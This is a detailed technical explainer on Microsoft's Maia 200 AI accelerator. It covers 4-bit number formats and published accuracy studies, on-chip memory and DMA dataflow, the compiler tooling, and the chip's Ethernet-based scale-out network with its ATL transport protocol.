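When the Reshaper converts to a narrower format, it can round to the nearest value or use stochastic rounding. For example, 2 and 3 are adjacent FP4 values. Rounding to the nearest value always turns 2.2 into 2, while stochastic rounding turns it into 3 20% of the time and into 2 otherwise. The stochastic results average 2.2, so errors tend to cancel when the chip adds many such numbers, but single errors can be larger than with rounding to the nearest value.

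The Reshaper also handles sparse matrices, in which many numbers are zero. In the 8:16 format, at most eight of every 16 numbers are non-zero, and in 4:16, at most four. The chip stores only the non-zero numbers and their positions, and the Reshaper puts the zeros back at full bandwidth. If a 16-bit mask marks the positions, a group of 16 FP8 numbers shrinks from 128 bits to 80 in the 8:16 format and to 48 in 4:16. The TTU still multiplies the restored zeros, so sparse storage saves memory and bandwidth but no arithmetic. It helps only if a model still works well after its developers set half or three-quarters of the numbers in a matrix to zero.

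### Does FP4 keep models accurate?

Dighe and Levin write that "formats such as FP4 can maintain robust model accuracy" and that industry results show this "consistently". Their post cites no specific study. Published tests support the statement for some models and methods, but directly converting a model to MXFP4 often reduces its accuracy substantially.

Three groups measured the accuracy lost when both weights and activations are converted to 4 bits. All three tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) was co-written by Torsten Hoefler, who also co-wrote the Maia 200 paper. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (Chhugani, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) came from Meta, and *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi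 and colleagues, 2026) came from AMD.

All three compared MXFP4 with NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. NVFP4 uses the same E2M1 elements, but only 16 of them share a scale, and the scale is an E4M3 number instead of a power of two. A further scale applies to the whole matrix. With NVFP4, the block in the example above could have a scale of 0.3125, and −1.90 would be rounded to −1.875. NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number.

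The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems the model solved. "Plain" means simply rounding each number to the nearest value.

| Study | 16-bit | MXFP4, plain | MXFP4, best method | NVFP4, plain | NVFP4, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egiazarian and colleagues | 85.1 | 67.9 | 75.7 | 78.4 | 82.6 |
| Chhugani and colleagues | 83.2 | 65.4 | 78.5 | 77.1 | – |
| Frumkin and colleagues | 85.4 | – | 79.6 | – | 82.7 |

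With plain MXFP4, the model got about a third of the problems wrong, roughly twice as many as in 16 bits. Losses were smaller on other tests. Across GSM8K and three tests of knowledge and language understanding, Egiazarian and colleagues found that plain MXFP4 kept 87.8% of the original score, plain NVFP4 kept 94.7%, and FP8 kept 99.6%.

Better conversion methods recovered part of the loss. GPTQ rounds the weights column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error. Rotation mixes the numbers in a group so that one very large number no longer forces a coarse scale on the others. It transforms weights and activations in matching ways, so their product stays the same apart from rounding. Egiazarian and colleagues combined the two methods and tuned the scales, raising MXFP4 to 93.3% of the original score, still below plain NVFP4.

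Chhugani and colleagues improved the choice of scales and added a finer scale for every 128 numbers. This raised the same Llama model's average score on six tests from 61.3% to 66.5% in MXFP4, compared with 67.0% in NVFP4 and 70.5% in 16-bit. The change slowed matrix multiplication on Nvidia hardware by an average of 6.2%. They used groups of 16, but Xu and colleagues describe MX support on Maia 200 with groups of 32, so the gain on Maia 200 might be smaller.

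The same study helps explain why a chip designer might still choose MX. The power-of-two scale accounts for most of the gap. Finer scales improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 3 to 4 decibels, cutting the power of the rounding errors by at least half, while smaller groups added only about 1 decibel. But in the study's model of a matrix unit, finer scales increase the area by 12.6%, compared with 2% for smaller groups. The estimate is based on a production design other than Maia's, so the increases in a TTU could differ.

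Larger models often lose less accuracy. Egiazarian and colleagues found that both formats could keep up to 98–99% of the original accuracy in large models. But Chhugani and colleagues found a large loss in DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger than the Llama model. Plain MXFP4 lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many subjects, from 83.2% to 72.5%. The model scored 82.7% with NVFP4 and 82.1% with the improved MXFP4. On GSM8K, an easier test, it scored about 96% in every format, so that test alone would not have revealed the loss.

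Frumkin and colleagues make the best case for MXFP4. They tried many combinations of methods on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and compared each format's best result on five common-sense tests. MXFP4 scored higher on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and NVFP4 on the other four. Methods that help one format can harm the other, so a comparison that uses the same method for both can be unfair to either. For example, rotation in groups of 32 raised MXFP4's average score by 1.17 percentage points and lowered NVFP4's by 0.45. AMD sells accelerators with MXFP4 hardware and has an interest in such a result, as Nvidia does in its own format. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model in each format. The loss differed from the BF16 baseline by about 2.5% with MXFP4 and 1.5% with NVFP4, but training is harder on a number format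 than inference is.

Maia's other FP4 format, E1M2, has had less attention, but Egiazarian and colleagues tested 4-bit integers, which have almost the same evenly spaced values. With MX scales and the best method, the integers kept 91.9% of the original score, compared with 93.3% for E2M1. With NVFP4's finer scales, the integers did better, keeping 97.1% compared with 96.1% for E2M1. E2M1 therefore looks like the better default for MX groups.

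Keeping only the weights in FP4 works much better. With FP6 activations and FP4 weights, Frumkin and colleagues' Llama model solved 85.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 85.4% in BF16, and it also matched BF16 on two language tests. FP8 activations could do just as well, because E4M3 includes every value of the FP6 format used in those tests. In older tests by Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues, plain rounding to MXFP4 lowered LLaMA-7B's score on Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, from 73.6% to 55.7%. The score fell only to 67.5% with FP8 activations and FP4 weights, and to 67.8% with FP6 activations. But 4-bit weights can do harm on their own. In the same mixed FP8 and FP4 format, GPT-3's score on international law questions fell from 50% to 33%.

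Maia 200 reaches its full FP4 rate only when both inputs are in FP4. If a model needs FP8 activations, decode loses little speed, because the chip still reads the weights from HBM at 4.25 bits each. Prefill with such a model would probably be limited to the FP8 peak, which is half the announced FP4 figure.

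## Design documents: memory, data movement and programming

The tile tensor unit (TTU) in a Maia 200 tile can multiply two blocks of FP4 numbers every clock cycle. At 2 GHz, one TTU reads 4.1 TB/s of input at full speed and 36 read 147 TB/s, but HBM delivers only 7 TB/s. To keep every TTU busy, the chip has to feed each block it fetches from HBM to a TTU about 21 times on average. This requires holding data on the die, and software decides which data to hold.

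### The memory levels

Weights and KV caches are in HBM. To reach a tensor unit, they usually pass through a cluster's SRAM (CSRAM) and then enter a tile.

| Memory | Size | Bandwidth | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTU operand memory | 3 MiB per tile | 2 TB/s for each of two inputs | Blocks the TTU will multiply next |
| TSRAM | about 2 MB per tile (estimate) | about 2.2 TB/s per tile (estimate) | Partial results, attention scores |
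| CSRAM | about 48 MB per cluster (estimate) | not published | Data for several tiles, buffers between steps |
| HBM3e | 216 GB per chip | 7 TB/s | Weights, KV caches |
| Memory of other chips | 216 GB each | 1.4 TB/s in each direction | The rest of the model |

Microsoft has published the SRAM total, 272 MB, but not how it is divided between tiles and clusters. The estimates use SemiAnalysis's figure of 80 MB for the tiles, which leaves 192 MB for the four clusters. The operand memories of 36 tiles add up to 113 MB, so the 80 MB probably covers TSRAM alone, and Microsoft may not count operand memory in its total. The TSRAM bandwidth is also inferred. In a paper for Signal65, Shrout gives the on-die SRAM bandwidth as 80 TB/s but doesn't specify the level. If 36 tiles each read 1,024 bytes, the size of one TTU input block, per cycle at 2.15 GHz, their combined bandwidth is 79 TB/s.

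Xu and colleagues sized the operand memory with Little's law, a formula from queueing theory. For a memory, it says that

data in reserve = bandwidth × delay.

A tile's 3 MiB covers a delay of 768 cycles, or 384 nanoseconds at 2 GHz. If data take longer than that to arrive, software has to request them earlier and stage them in TSRAM or CSRAM.

The HBM consists of six stacks of 36 GB. In online notes on Maia 200, Lockwood infers from the packaging and die photographs that each stack has 12 layers of DRAM. At 7 TB/s, the chip takes 31 milliseconds to read all 216 GB. Microsoft's slowest target is 30 milliseconds per token, so the HBM holds about as much data as the chip could read in that time.

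The SRAM and HBM both use error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair a flipped bit. The chip can also scrub its memories on demand, reading through them to correct such errors before more accumulate.

### What fits

The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 531 GB in MXFP4. Two chips have 432 GB of HBM, so the weights need at least three. Three chips have 648 GB, which leaves 117 GB for the KV caches of users' conversations. A tray of four chips has 864 GB and leaves 333 GB, nearly three times as much.

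Suppose this model has 60 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and stores 128 one-byte numbers per head for each key and each value. Its cache then takes

2 × 60 × 8 × 128 = 122,880 bytes per token.

With conversations of 100,000 tokens each, three chips have room for 9 users and four chips for 27. The example leaves out the memory needed for activations and programs. In MXFP8 the same weights would take 1,031 GB, more than the memory of a whole tray.

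If every token uses all the weights, four chips take 19 milliseconds to read them at full bandwidth. Reading 27 full caches as well raises the time to 31 milliseconds. Most models of this size are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token, but a large batch can still use most of the experts.

The SRAM can hold single matrices but is far too small for a whole model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, one layer's key projection takes 3.7 MB in BF16 and would fit in one cluster. An up projection takes 136 MB and would have to be split across at least three clusters. Keeping either matrix in SRAM until the next token would rarely help, because the rest of the model's 14 GB of weights has to pass through in the meantime.

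Activations and intermediate results are better candidates for TSRAM. During prefill of a 16,384-token prompt, each of Qwen's 28 query heads compares every token with itself and all earlier ones, producing 134 million scores per head. At 2 bytes each, one layer's scores take up 7.5 GB. Writing them to HBM and reading them back would take 2.1 milliseconds per layer, or 60 milliseconds for the model. Software can avoid this traffic by processing the scores in small blocks and keeping each block in TSRAM until the tile has used it. Dighe and Levin recommend TSRAM for these partial products, and for as much of the queries, keys and values as fits.

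The design documents describe other uses for CSRAM. When chips exchange data, it can hold a complete incoming message while a tile adds up the contents. It can also pass the output of one kernel (a program for a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication) to the next without going through HBM.

### The on-chip network and the DMA engines

The network-on-chip (NoC) is a mesh that connects the clusters, memory controllers and input/output units. It has one plane for data and another for control messages, such as the signal that a block is ready, so these tiny messages do not have to wait behind large data transfers. If both shared a hypothetical 1 TB/s link, a message stuck behind a 1 MB transfer would arrive a microsecond late, and a 2 GHz tile waiting for it would lose 2,000 cycles.

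The NoC also supports multicast, which sends one copy of the data to several destinations. If four clusters need the same 100 MB of weights, reading them from HBM four times would take 57 microseconds. With multicast, the chip reads them once, in 14 microseconds, and the network delivers them to each cluster's CSRAM.

Software can assign a priority to each transfer command, and the memory controllers also follow priorities. A small result that a user is waiting for can therefore overtake a bulk transfer. A dedicated one-dimensional mesh connects tiles in the same cluster and lets them read and write each other's SRAM without using CSRAM or HBM.

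DMA engines carry out the transfers. Engines in the tiles move data between TSRAM and CSRAM, those in the clusters move data between CSRAM and HBM or between clusters, and those in the network block send data to other chips. Xu and colleagues report "many dozens" of these engines and say they take up a negligible part of the die.

A single DMA command can describe a block with up to four dimensions, which is useful because a block of a matrix is rarely contiguous in memory. For example, a TTU may need 32 rows of 64 FP4 numbers from a matrix that is 3,584 numbers wide. In memory, this block consists of 32 pieces of 32 bytes, each starting 1,792 bytes after the previous one. One command gives the starting address, the length of each piece, the distance between the starts of consecutive pieces (the stride) and the number of pieces. Without a DMA engine, a processor would have to calculate the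 addresses itself. For blocks with no regular pattern, the engines also accept lists of addresses (scatter/gather).

### Software-defined dataflow

Microsoft calls this design Software Defined Locally Accessed dataflow, or SDLA. Xu and colleagues place it in a classification modelled on Michael Flynn's 1972 taxonomy, which sorts processors by how many streams of instructions and data they handle. They sort designs by whether compute units can reach all data or only data in nearby memories, and by whether data movement is part of the program that does the calculations or has separate instructions.

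| | Load and store instructions within the computation | Separate instructions for data movement |
|---|---|---|
| **Global data access** | Ordinary multicore CPUs | CPUs with programmable DMA units, such as Intel's Data Streaming Accelerator |
| **Local data access** | GPUs, Cerebras's wafer-sized chips | Maia 200, AMD's XDNA, SambaNova's dataflow chips |

On Maia, a control program instructs a DMA engine to bring in a block of data and the TTU to multiply it, and the two engines then work independently. A CPU program that adds two numbers, by contrast, loads them, adds them and stores the result in one stream of instructions.

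The designs in the table partly overlap. GPUs have local memories, but their threads can also read from a large shared memory through caches. Since the Hopper generation, Nvidia's GPUs have included a Tensor Memory Accelerator, which copies blocks of data in the background much as Maia's DMA engines do. Expert GPU programmers also reserve some groups of threads for loading data while others calculate. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that GPUs may also be moving toward explicit data movement. They argue that Nvidia had to fit the new engine into an older thread system and broke backward compatibility between Hopper and Blackwell, the next generation, whereas Microsoft designed for explicit data movement from the start. Maia 100 already used this approach.

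### One dataflow instruction

Control processors at the chip, cluster and tile levels run C or C++ programs that put instructions into queues. Each engine has its own hardware queue. An instruction consists of up to two conditions to wait for, an operation, and up to two signals to send afterwards. The operation can be a DMA transfer, a matrix multiplication or a whole program on the vector processor.

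The conditions and signals use semaphores, which are hardware counters. An instruction can wait until a semaphore reaches a chosen threshold, and can raise or lower the semaphore by a chosen amount.

In this example, a tile has room for two sets of inputs. A semaphore named "free" counts the empty places and starts at 2. Another, "full", counts the sets that are ready and starts at 0. Each load instruction waits for an empty place, lowers "free" by one, copies the data and raises "full" by one. Each multiplication waits for a ready set, lowers "full" by one, runs and raises "free" by one. Loading and multiplying each take 100 nanoseconds, an invented figure.

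| Time | DMA engine | TTU | Free | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ns | starts loading set 1 | waits | 1 | 0 |
| 100 ns | starts loading set 2 | starts multiplying set 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 ns | starts loading set 3 | starts multiplying set 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 ns | starts loading set 4 | starts multiplying set 3 | 0 | 0 |

After the first 100 nanoseconds, both engines are busy. Ten sets take 1,100 nanoseconds, compared with 2,000 if the engines took turns. If one load takes 150 nanoseconds instead of 100, the TTU starts that set 50 nanoseconds late, but the result is still correct. Software therefore has to order the work correctly but does not need to predict its exact timing.

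An instruction may need to wait on more than two conditions. For example, a multiplication may need activations from one transfer, weights from another and space for its output. Both transfers can raise the same semaphore, and the multiplication waits for it to reach 2, which leaves the other condition free for the output space. Programmers can also chain instructions to add more conditions.

The control processors queue work ahead of time, so the engines never wait for instructions as long as the control program can determine in advance what they should do.

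### A mixture-of-experts layer

In a mixture-of-experts model, the control program cannot determine in advance where to send the data. Suppose a layer has 64 experts on several tiles and chips, and the model routes each token to two of them. The routing depends on the token's activations, which do not exist until the previous layer has finished.

Before the activations arrive, Maia's control program queues the multiplication that scores the experts and the vector program that compares the scores. The experts have not been chosen yet, so the control program also sets up a transfer to each possible destination without starting any of them.

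When the activations are ready, a semaphore starts the scoring, and the TTU writes 64 scores per token into TSRAM. The vector processor picks the two highest and produces the transfer addresses. It sends the result to the tile's control processor, which starts the prepared transfers to the chosen experts. The DMA engine gets these addresses from the vector processor. The handover takes a few cycles, and the data can then go to another tile, cluster or chip.

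This procedure makes the decision fast but does not balance the load across experts. If 320 tokens each go to two of 64 experts, the average expert receives 10, but a popular one may receive 30. In decode, the extra arithmetic adds little time because reading an expert's weights takes longer than computing with them. With one-byte weights and FP8 arithmetic, reading remains the slower step up to about 337 tokens per expert. In prefill, an expert may receive thousands of tokens, and the other tiles may have to wait for the busiest one. Software also has to reserve memory for incoming tokens before it can count them.

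Xu and colleagues designed the control path with mixture-of-experts models in mind, but they do not report testing a mixture-of-experts layer. Their run of a complete model uses Qwen 2.5 7B, which has no experts.

### Caches or software-managed memory

Maia's SRAM is a scratchpad, which means that a program puts data at a particular address and the data stay there until a program overwrites them. Most processors use caches, in which the hardware keeps copies of recently used data. A cache stores data in lines, often of 64 or 128 bytes, and tags each line with its address in main memory. When the cache is full, the hardware chooses a line to discard, commonly the least recently used (LRU). Maia's SRAM has no tags and no rule for choosing what to discard.

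Xu and colleagues argue that caches waste silicon and energy. They cite studies that put the overhead of tags and related circuits at 30–35% in area and energy and 10–15% in delay. They give a combined overhead of "up to 43%" for area multiplied by time, which matches the two lower figures (1.30 × 1.10 = 1.43). The two higher figures would give 55%.

These percentages may be too high for a large accelerator. One of the two studies behind them dates from 2002, and both, according to their titles, concern embedded systems, which usually have small processors. On a 128-byte line, a 4-byte tag adds only about 3% to the storage, although the circuits that compare tags and choose lines add more. The percentages also apply only to the memory, which Xu and colleagues say takes up less than 20% of Maia 200's die. An extra 35% would therefore use less than 7% of the die, which is significant on a chip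 this size but not enough by itself to determine the design.

They also cite a theoretical limit on how badly a cache can perform. If an LRU cache has *k* places and an ideally managed scratchpad has *h*, the cache fetches at most about

*k* / (*k* − *h* + 1)

times as much data. When the cache is twice as large, this is just under 2. Twice the memory and twice the fetches give the factor of "about four" that Xu and colleagues use, and they go on to describe energy and cost savings of "up to four times". But the limit describes the worst possible program, and it multiplies two different costs. It is not a measurement of what Maia saves.

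A cache can do much worse than a scratchpad of the same size. Suppose a program reads five blocks in a fixed cycle and the cache has room for four. LRU discards the block that the program will read next, so all five reads in every round go to main memory. With a scratchpad, software can keep three blocks in place and pass the other two through the remaining space, which takes two fetches per round. Decode has a similar pattern on a larger scale, since the chip reads the same weights in the same order for every token. On a CPU or GPU, programmers can use special instructions to stop such streams from pushing more useful data out of the cache.

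Marinelli and colleagues (2023), whom Xu and colleagues cite, give a more realistic estimate of the benefit. They rewrote a set of programs by hand to use scratchpads instead of caches, and the programs ran 13% faster on average. Some of those programs had unpredictable data access, which should favour caches, so AI workloads might gain more.

The argument for scratchpads depends on memory accesses being predictable. Xu and colleagues call a program "data oblivious" if a few parameters, available when the compiler runs, determine all its memory accesses. Matrix multiplication qualifies because its addresses depend on the sizes of the matrices, not the numbers in them. Softmax and most other steps in a language model also have predictable accesses. A database search doesn't, because each record it reads may determine which one it reads next.

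A service with many users is less regular because requests join and leave the batch, answers end early, and mixture-of-experts layers determine at run time where to send data. Xu and colleagues argue that software can treat some of these changes as parameters of a fixed plan, and that the others are too rare to affect speed. This is convincing for batching, where the plan can stay the same while the number of users changes, but harder to assess for mixtures of experts without a benchmark.

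### The burden on programmers

A mistake with semaphores can make a program produce wrong results or hang, whereas a mistake with a cache usually makes it slower. In the example with two places for inputs, a multiplication that did not wait for "full" could read a half-loaded block. If it did not raise "free", the DMA engine would eventually wait forever. According to ServeTheHome's report from Hot Chips, SDLA also requires kernels tuned to the hardware for the best performance.

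Microsoft lets most developers avoid this work. They can start with PyTorch, the most widely used framework for AI models, and call ready-made kernels from Microsoft's library. If the library has no suitable kernel, they can write one in Triton, OpenAI's language for GPU programming, and the Maia compiler translates it. For full control over memory and data movement, they can use NPL (Nested Parallel Language). Xu and colleagues call it NEPAL and describe it as a simple language based on C++.

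The slides on Maia 100 by Xu and Ramakrishnan show how much work the compiler can save. FlashAttention, a method that computes attention in blocks so that the full set of scores never goes to main memory, took hundreds of lines in Triton and thousands in the low-level Maia interface that preceded NPL. In Triton, programmers wrote code for a cluster, and the compiler handled semaphores, memory and the overlap of loading and calculation. In the low-level interface, they wrote separate programs for clusters, tiles and vector processors. For a model that needed only existing kernels, Microsoft promised a change of a single line in PyTorch. (The example on the slide changes two: one imports the Maia software and the other selects the device.)

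Shrout reports Microsoft's observation that a fairly small set of kernels takes up much of a model's running time. A few specialists can therefore tune those kernels for everyone else. Xu and colleagues point out that GPUs also need expert tuning, since researchers have published four FlashAttention papers to adapt the method to successive GPU designs.

It is still unclear how much speed developers lose by staying with the easier tools. In the Qwen test, standard kernels called from PyTorch reached more than 70% of the estimated maximum, a good result for code without special tuning. But the August paper does not cover the software stack or compare Triton kernels with NPL kernels.

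Triton may also not give developers the "complete portability" that Microsoft described in a post about Maia 100. According to OpenAI, Triton automates SRAM use and scheduling within each of a GPU's processors, but programmers still decide how to divide the work between processors. A division that suits a GPU with more than a hundred small processors may work poorly on a chip with four large clusters.

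Meta has faced similar problems on MTIA, its own AI accelerator, where kernels must also manage DMA transfers explicitly. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports that Triton's open-source compiler was incompatible with the chip's requirements, so the engineers built a new one "from the ground up" and reused only the part that reads the source code. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025) adds that the hardware forced "notable deviations" from standard Triton. Maia's compiler could be closer to standard Triton, but Microsoft has not published a test of how many existing Triton kernels run on it unchanged.

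The MTIA work also suggests that language models could reduce the burden by writing the kernels. In that work, detailed error messages from the compiler help the models adapt ordinary Triton code to the MTIA chip. Maia's SDK (software development kit) includes a simulator, a debugger, a profiler and a cost calculator, which could support the same method.

Low-level code may also need rewriting for the next chip. Peddie (2026), in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference*, reports that Maia 300 moves from uniform to non-uniform memory across several chiplets, so software can place data near the units that use it. A compiler could hide much of this change from Triton programmers, but developers who place data by hand in NPL would probably have to revise their kernels to benefit.

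Few outsiders have said in public what the tools are like to use. Guthrie's announcement invited developers, start-ups and academics to sign up for a preview of the SDK. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026) noted the same day that it was unclear when Azure customers could use Maia servers. The two readers who commented under Dighe and Levin's post discussed the design and did not report using the tools. One asked for support for PJRT, an interface that lets frameworks such as Google's JAX run on different chips. The other, who was promoting a rival chip design, complained of a "memory tax" from software-managed memory.

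Techzine's *Microsoft's Azure Maia chief on the complex future of AI compute* points out that no competitor has matched the software ecosystem around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and that promising hardware has failed before because of this gap. Microsoft is less exposed to the problem than a company that sells chips, because its own engineers can prepare the models it offers as a service, and customers who use those models never have to program Maia. An outside developer with an unusual model would depend much more on the compiler, and no such developer has yet published a benchmark.

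## Design documents: the Ethernet network

A model with a trillion weights needs at least three Maia 200 chips, so the model's speed also depends on the links between them. Maia 200's network hardware is on the die. Each chip connects by Ethernet to three other chips on the same tray and, through switches, to up to 6,140 more.

### Traffic from a divided model

Operators can divide a model between layers or within them. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next chip. This causes little traffic, but a token must still pass through all the chips in turn, so it takes about as long as it would on one chip with enough memory. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every weight matrix. Four chips can read their slices at the same time, which takes a quarter as long as one chip reading them all, but they must combine their results twice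 per layer, once after attention and once after the feed-forward step.

They do this with an all-reduce, an operation in which every chip contributes partial sums and receives the totals. Suppose a model has 60 layers and represents each token as 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes. When the model decodes for 64 users, each chip has 1.05 MB of partial sums. In a common method, each of the four chips collects a quarter of the sums from the other three, adds them up and sends back the totals. Each chip therefore sends 0.52 MB to each of the others, 120 times per token. During prefill of a 16,384-token prompt, it sends 134 MB to each, also 120 times.

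If prefill and decode run on different machines, the KV cache has to cross the network too. Mixture-of-experts models add all-to-all traffic, in which every chip sends different data to every other chip, because a token's experts can be on any chip.

### Network controllers on the die

A network controller divides data into packets and sends them over a link. Maia 200 has 28 controllers, each with a 400 Gb/s Ethernet link:

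28 × 400 Gb/s = 11,200 Gb/s = 1.4 TB/s.

The links can send and receive at full speed at the same time, so Microsoft also quotes 2.8 TB/s, the total for both directions. Guthrie's announcement gives only the larger figure.

Many accelerators have on-chip controllers for fast links to nearby chips but need separate network cards for longer distances. In AMD's Helios racks, each GPU has up to three 800 Gb/s cards, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios MI400 System Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Maia 200 uses its on-chip controllers for both, which Dighe and Levin say avoids the cost and power of external cards.

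Programmers use the controllers much like the chip's other DMA engines, and the data can go straight into another chip's HBM or cluster SRAM. Microsoft designed the controllers for low area and energy use but has not published figures for either.

### The fully connected quad

Each tray holds four chips in a square. Each chip connects directly to the other three without a switch, an arrangement Microsoft calls a fully connected quad.

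| Destination | Controllers | Bandwidth each way |
|---|---|---|
| North–south neighbour | 6 | 300 GB/s |
| East–west neighbour | 7 | 350 GB/s |
| Diagonal neighbour | 7 | 350 GB/s |
| Switches | 8 | 400 GB/s |

Twenty direct links do not divide evenly among three neighbours. Xu and colleagues point out that software can send 50 GB/s of the north–south traffic through the switches, which leaves 350 GB/s for each neighbour and 350 GB/s for the rest of the network.

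The next table shows how long the all-reduces in the example take, counting only transmission time and using 300 GB/s for the direct links. The last column is for a hypothetical Maia with all 28 links going to switches.

| Work | Direct links | Eight switched links | 28 switched links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, per token | 0.21 ms | 0.47 ms | 0.13 ms |
| Prefill, whole prompt | 54 ms | 121 ms | 35 ms |

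The all-switched chip has the shortest times because it can use all its bandwidth for the quad. However, each decoded token requires 240 sequential exchanges, two per all-reduce. If the switch added half a microsecond to each, decode would take another 0.12 ms and the direct links would be faster. In prefill, the extra delay would hardly matter. The stronger argument for direct links is their cost, because a tray's 40 links need no switch ports.

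The design comes from earlier research on networks for training. In *HammingMesh* (2022), Hoefler, Bonato and colleagues proposed connecting accelerators on the same board with cheap, short metal traces and connecting the boards through switches. They simulated several such networks and estimated their cost from 2022 prices. The usual comparison is a fat tree, a network built entirely from tiers of switches.

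| Network | Cost, about 1,000 chips | Cost, about 16,000 chips | All-to-all bandwidth, share of each chip's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat tree, full bandwidth | $25.3 million | $680 million | 99–100% |
| Fat tree, 75% reduced | $13.2 million | $271 million | 24–26% |
| HammingMesh, 2 × 2 boards | $5.4 million | $224 million | 25% |

HammingMesh reached 92–98% of the best possible all-reduce speed, so almost all the performance lost in exchange for the savings was in all-to-all traffic. In the small cluster, it cost 59% less than a fat tree with the same weakness, but in the large cluster it cost only 17% less. These figures do not apply directly to Maia 200, which adds diagonal links to the board and uses a simpler arrangement of switches.

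### Two tiers of switches and 6,144 chips

The eight switched links of each chip go to four separate networks, called planes, with two links to each. The switches have 128 ports of 400 Gb/s. In every plane, one first-tier switch serves a rack of 48 chips on 12 trays. Those chips take up 96 ports, and the other 32 ports lead to 32 second-tier switches. A second-tier switch has one port for each first-tier switch in its plane, so it can join 128 racks:

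128 × 48 = 6,144 chips.

A plane of this size has 128 first-tier and 32 second-tier switches, and the four planes together have 640. If all 28 links of every chip went to switches in the same arrangement, Microsoft would need 14 planes and 2,240 switches.

Dividing the network into planes lets it connect more chips. With a single plane, all eight of a chip's links would go to the same first-tier switch. Each of these switches would have room for only 12 chips, and the network would be limited to 1,536. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes the same method on a larger scale. Splitting each 800 Gb/s interface into eight 100 Gb/s links lets OpenAI connect about 131,000 GPUs with two tiers of switches.

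The 6,144 limit applies to this two-tier layout, not to the chip. Xu and colleagues write that additional tiers could connect hundreds of thousands of chips, and that Microsoft also runs smaller groups.

A first-tier switch has 96 links to its rack and 32 for traffic to other racks, a 3:1 oversubscription. A chip can send 400 GB/s to other trays in its rack, but if all 48 chips send to other racks at once, each gets 133 GB/s. For example, the KV cache of a 100,000-token conversation in the trillion-parameter model described earlier takes up 12.3 GB. If four chips each send a quarter of it, the transfer takes 7.7 ms within a rack and 23 ms between busy racks.

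Without oversubscription, each first-tier switch would have 64 ports for chips and 64 for the second tier. The maximum number of chips would fall to 4,096, and the network would need 768 switches, which is 80% more switches per chip.

### One transfer with ATL

Ethernet carries packets between machines but does not guarantee that a complete message arrives. On Maia 200, that is the job of the AI Transport Layer (ATL), now in its second version. Suppose chip A has activations that chip B needs:

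1. A control program on A queues a send, and one on B queues a receive. Each names a semaphore that starts the operation and another that signals its completion.
2. When B's start semaphore fires, B sends A a short message with the address of a free buffer.
3. A waits until it has this address and its own start semaphore has fired. It then writes the data straight into B's memory.
4. When all the data have arrived, B raises its completion semaphore and acknowledges the write.
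5. A receives the acknowledgement and raises its own completion semaphore. It can now overwrite the original data.

The data never arrive before a buffer is ready, so the controllers do not need memory for unexpected messages. If a packet is lost, A reads the data again from the same location.

The disadvantage is the time it takes to send the address. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) puts the delay for this type of protocol at one round trip in the worst case. If a message takes 1 microsecond to cross the network in each direction (an invented figure), sending the address adds at most 2 microseconds. That is short compared with the 20 microseconds it takes to send 1 MB over one controller, but much longer than the time it takes to send 4 KiB, which is less than 0.1 microseconds. Microsoft optimised ATL for messages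 larger than 4 KiB.

If B offers its buffer early enough, the delay disappears. This should often be possible because Maia's control programs queue work ahead of time. It is harder in mixture-of-experts layers, where the sending chip is not known in advance.

### Many paths, lost packets and congestion

Two chips in different racks can reach each other through any of 128 second-tier switches, 32 in each plane. In ordinary Ethernet networks, a switch picks the output port by hashing fields in the packet header, so all packets of one transfer take the same path. If a switch assigns 32 transfers to 32 uplinks at random, on average 36% of the uplinks stay idle while others carry two or more transfers.

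ATL avoids this with packet spraying, which sends the packets of a single message along many paths. The sender puts a different number, called an entropy value, into a header field that the switches use in their hash. Packets can then arrive in any order. Each one goes directly to its place in memory, and both chips mark off the packets in a bitmap.

Xu and colleagues write that ATL chooses paths much like REPS, a method from ETH Zurich and Microsoft (Bonato, Kabbani and colleagues, *REPS*, 2024). The receiver returns each packet's entropy value with the acknowledgement. If no switch has marked the packet as delayed by congestion, the sender stores the value to reuse. Otherwise, it discards the value. When the sender has no good values left, it tries random ones.

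In simulations with all links working, REPS was up to six times as fast as fixed paths and up to 1.25 times as fast as random spraying. It helps more when links fail. In Bonato and colleagues' example, the switches take 10 milliseconds to stop using a broken 400 Gb/s cable, and the sender could lose more than 120,000 packets in that time. When REPS detects a likely failure, it reuses paths that recently worked, which cuts the loss to about 1,000 packets. Microsoft has not published equivalent tests of ATL.

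ATL resends only the missing packets. Many older networks use a simpler method called go-back-N, in which the sender resends the lost packet and everything it sent afterwards. If the tenth of 256 packets is lost and the sender has already sent them all, go-back-N resends 247 packets, while ATL resends one. Go-back-N also works badly with spraying because a late packet looks like a lost one.

To limit congestion, ATL sets a window, which limits how much unacknowledged data a sender may have in transit. With a round trip of 4 microseconds, for example, one controller would need a window of 200 KB to keep its link busy. A larger window would mainly fill the switches' buffers. The network also uses priority flow control (PFC), which lets a switch with a nearly full buffer pause the device sending to it. This prevents most losses from congestion, but Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues note that the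 pauses can spread through the network and delay packets for destinations that are not busy, and that each port needs spare buffer space. Spraying and windows should make pauses rarer, but Microsoft has not reported how often they occur.

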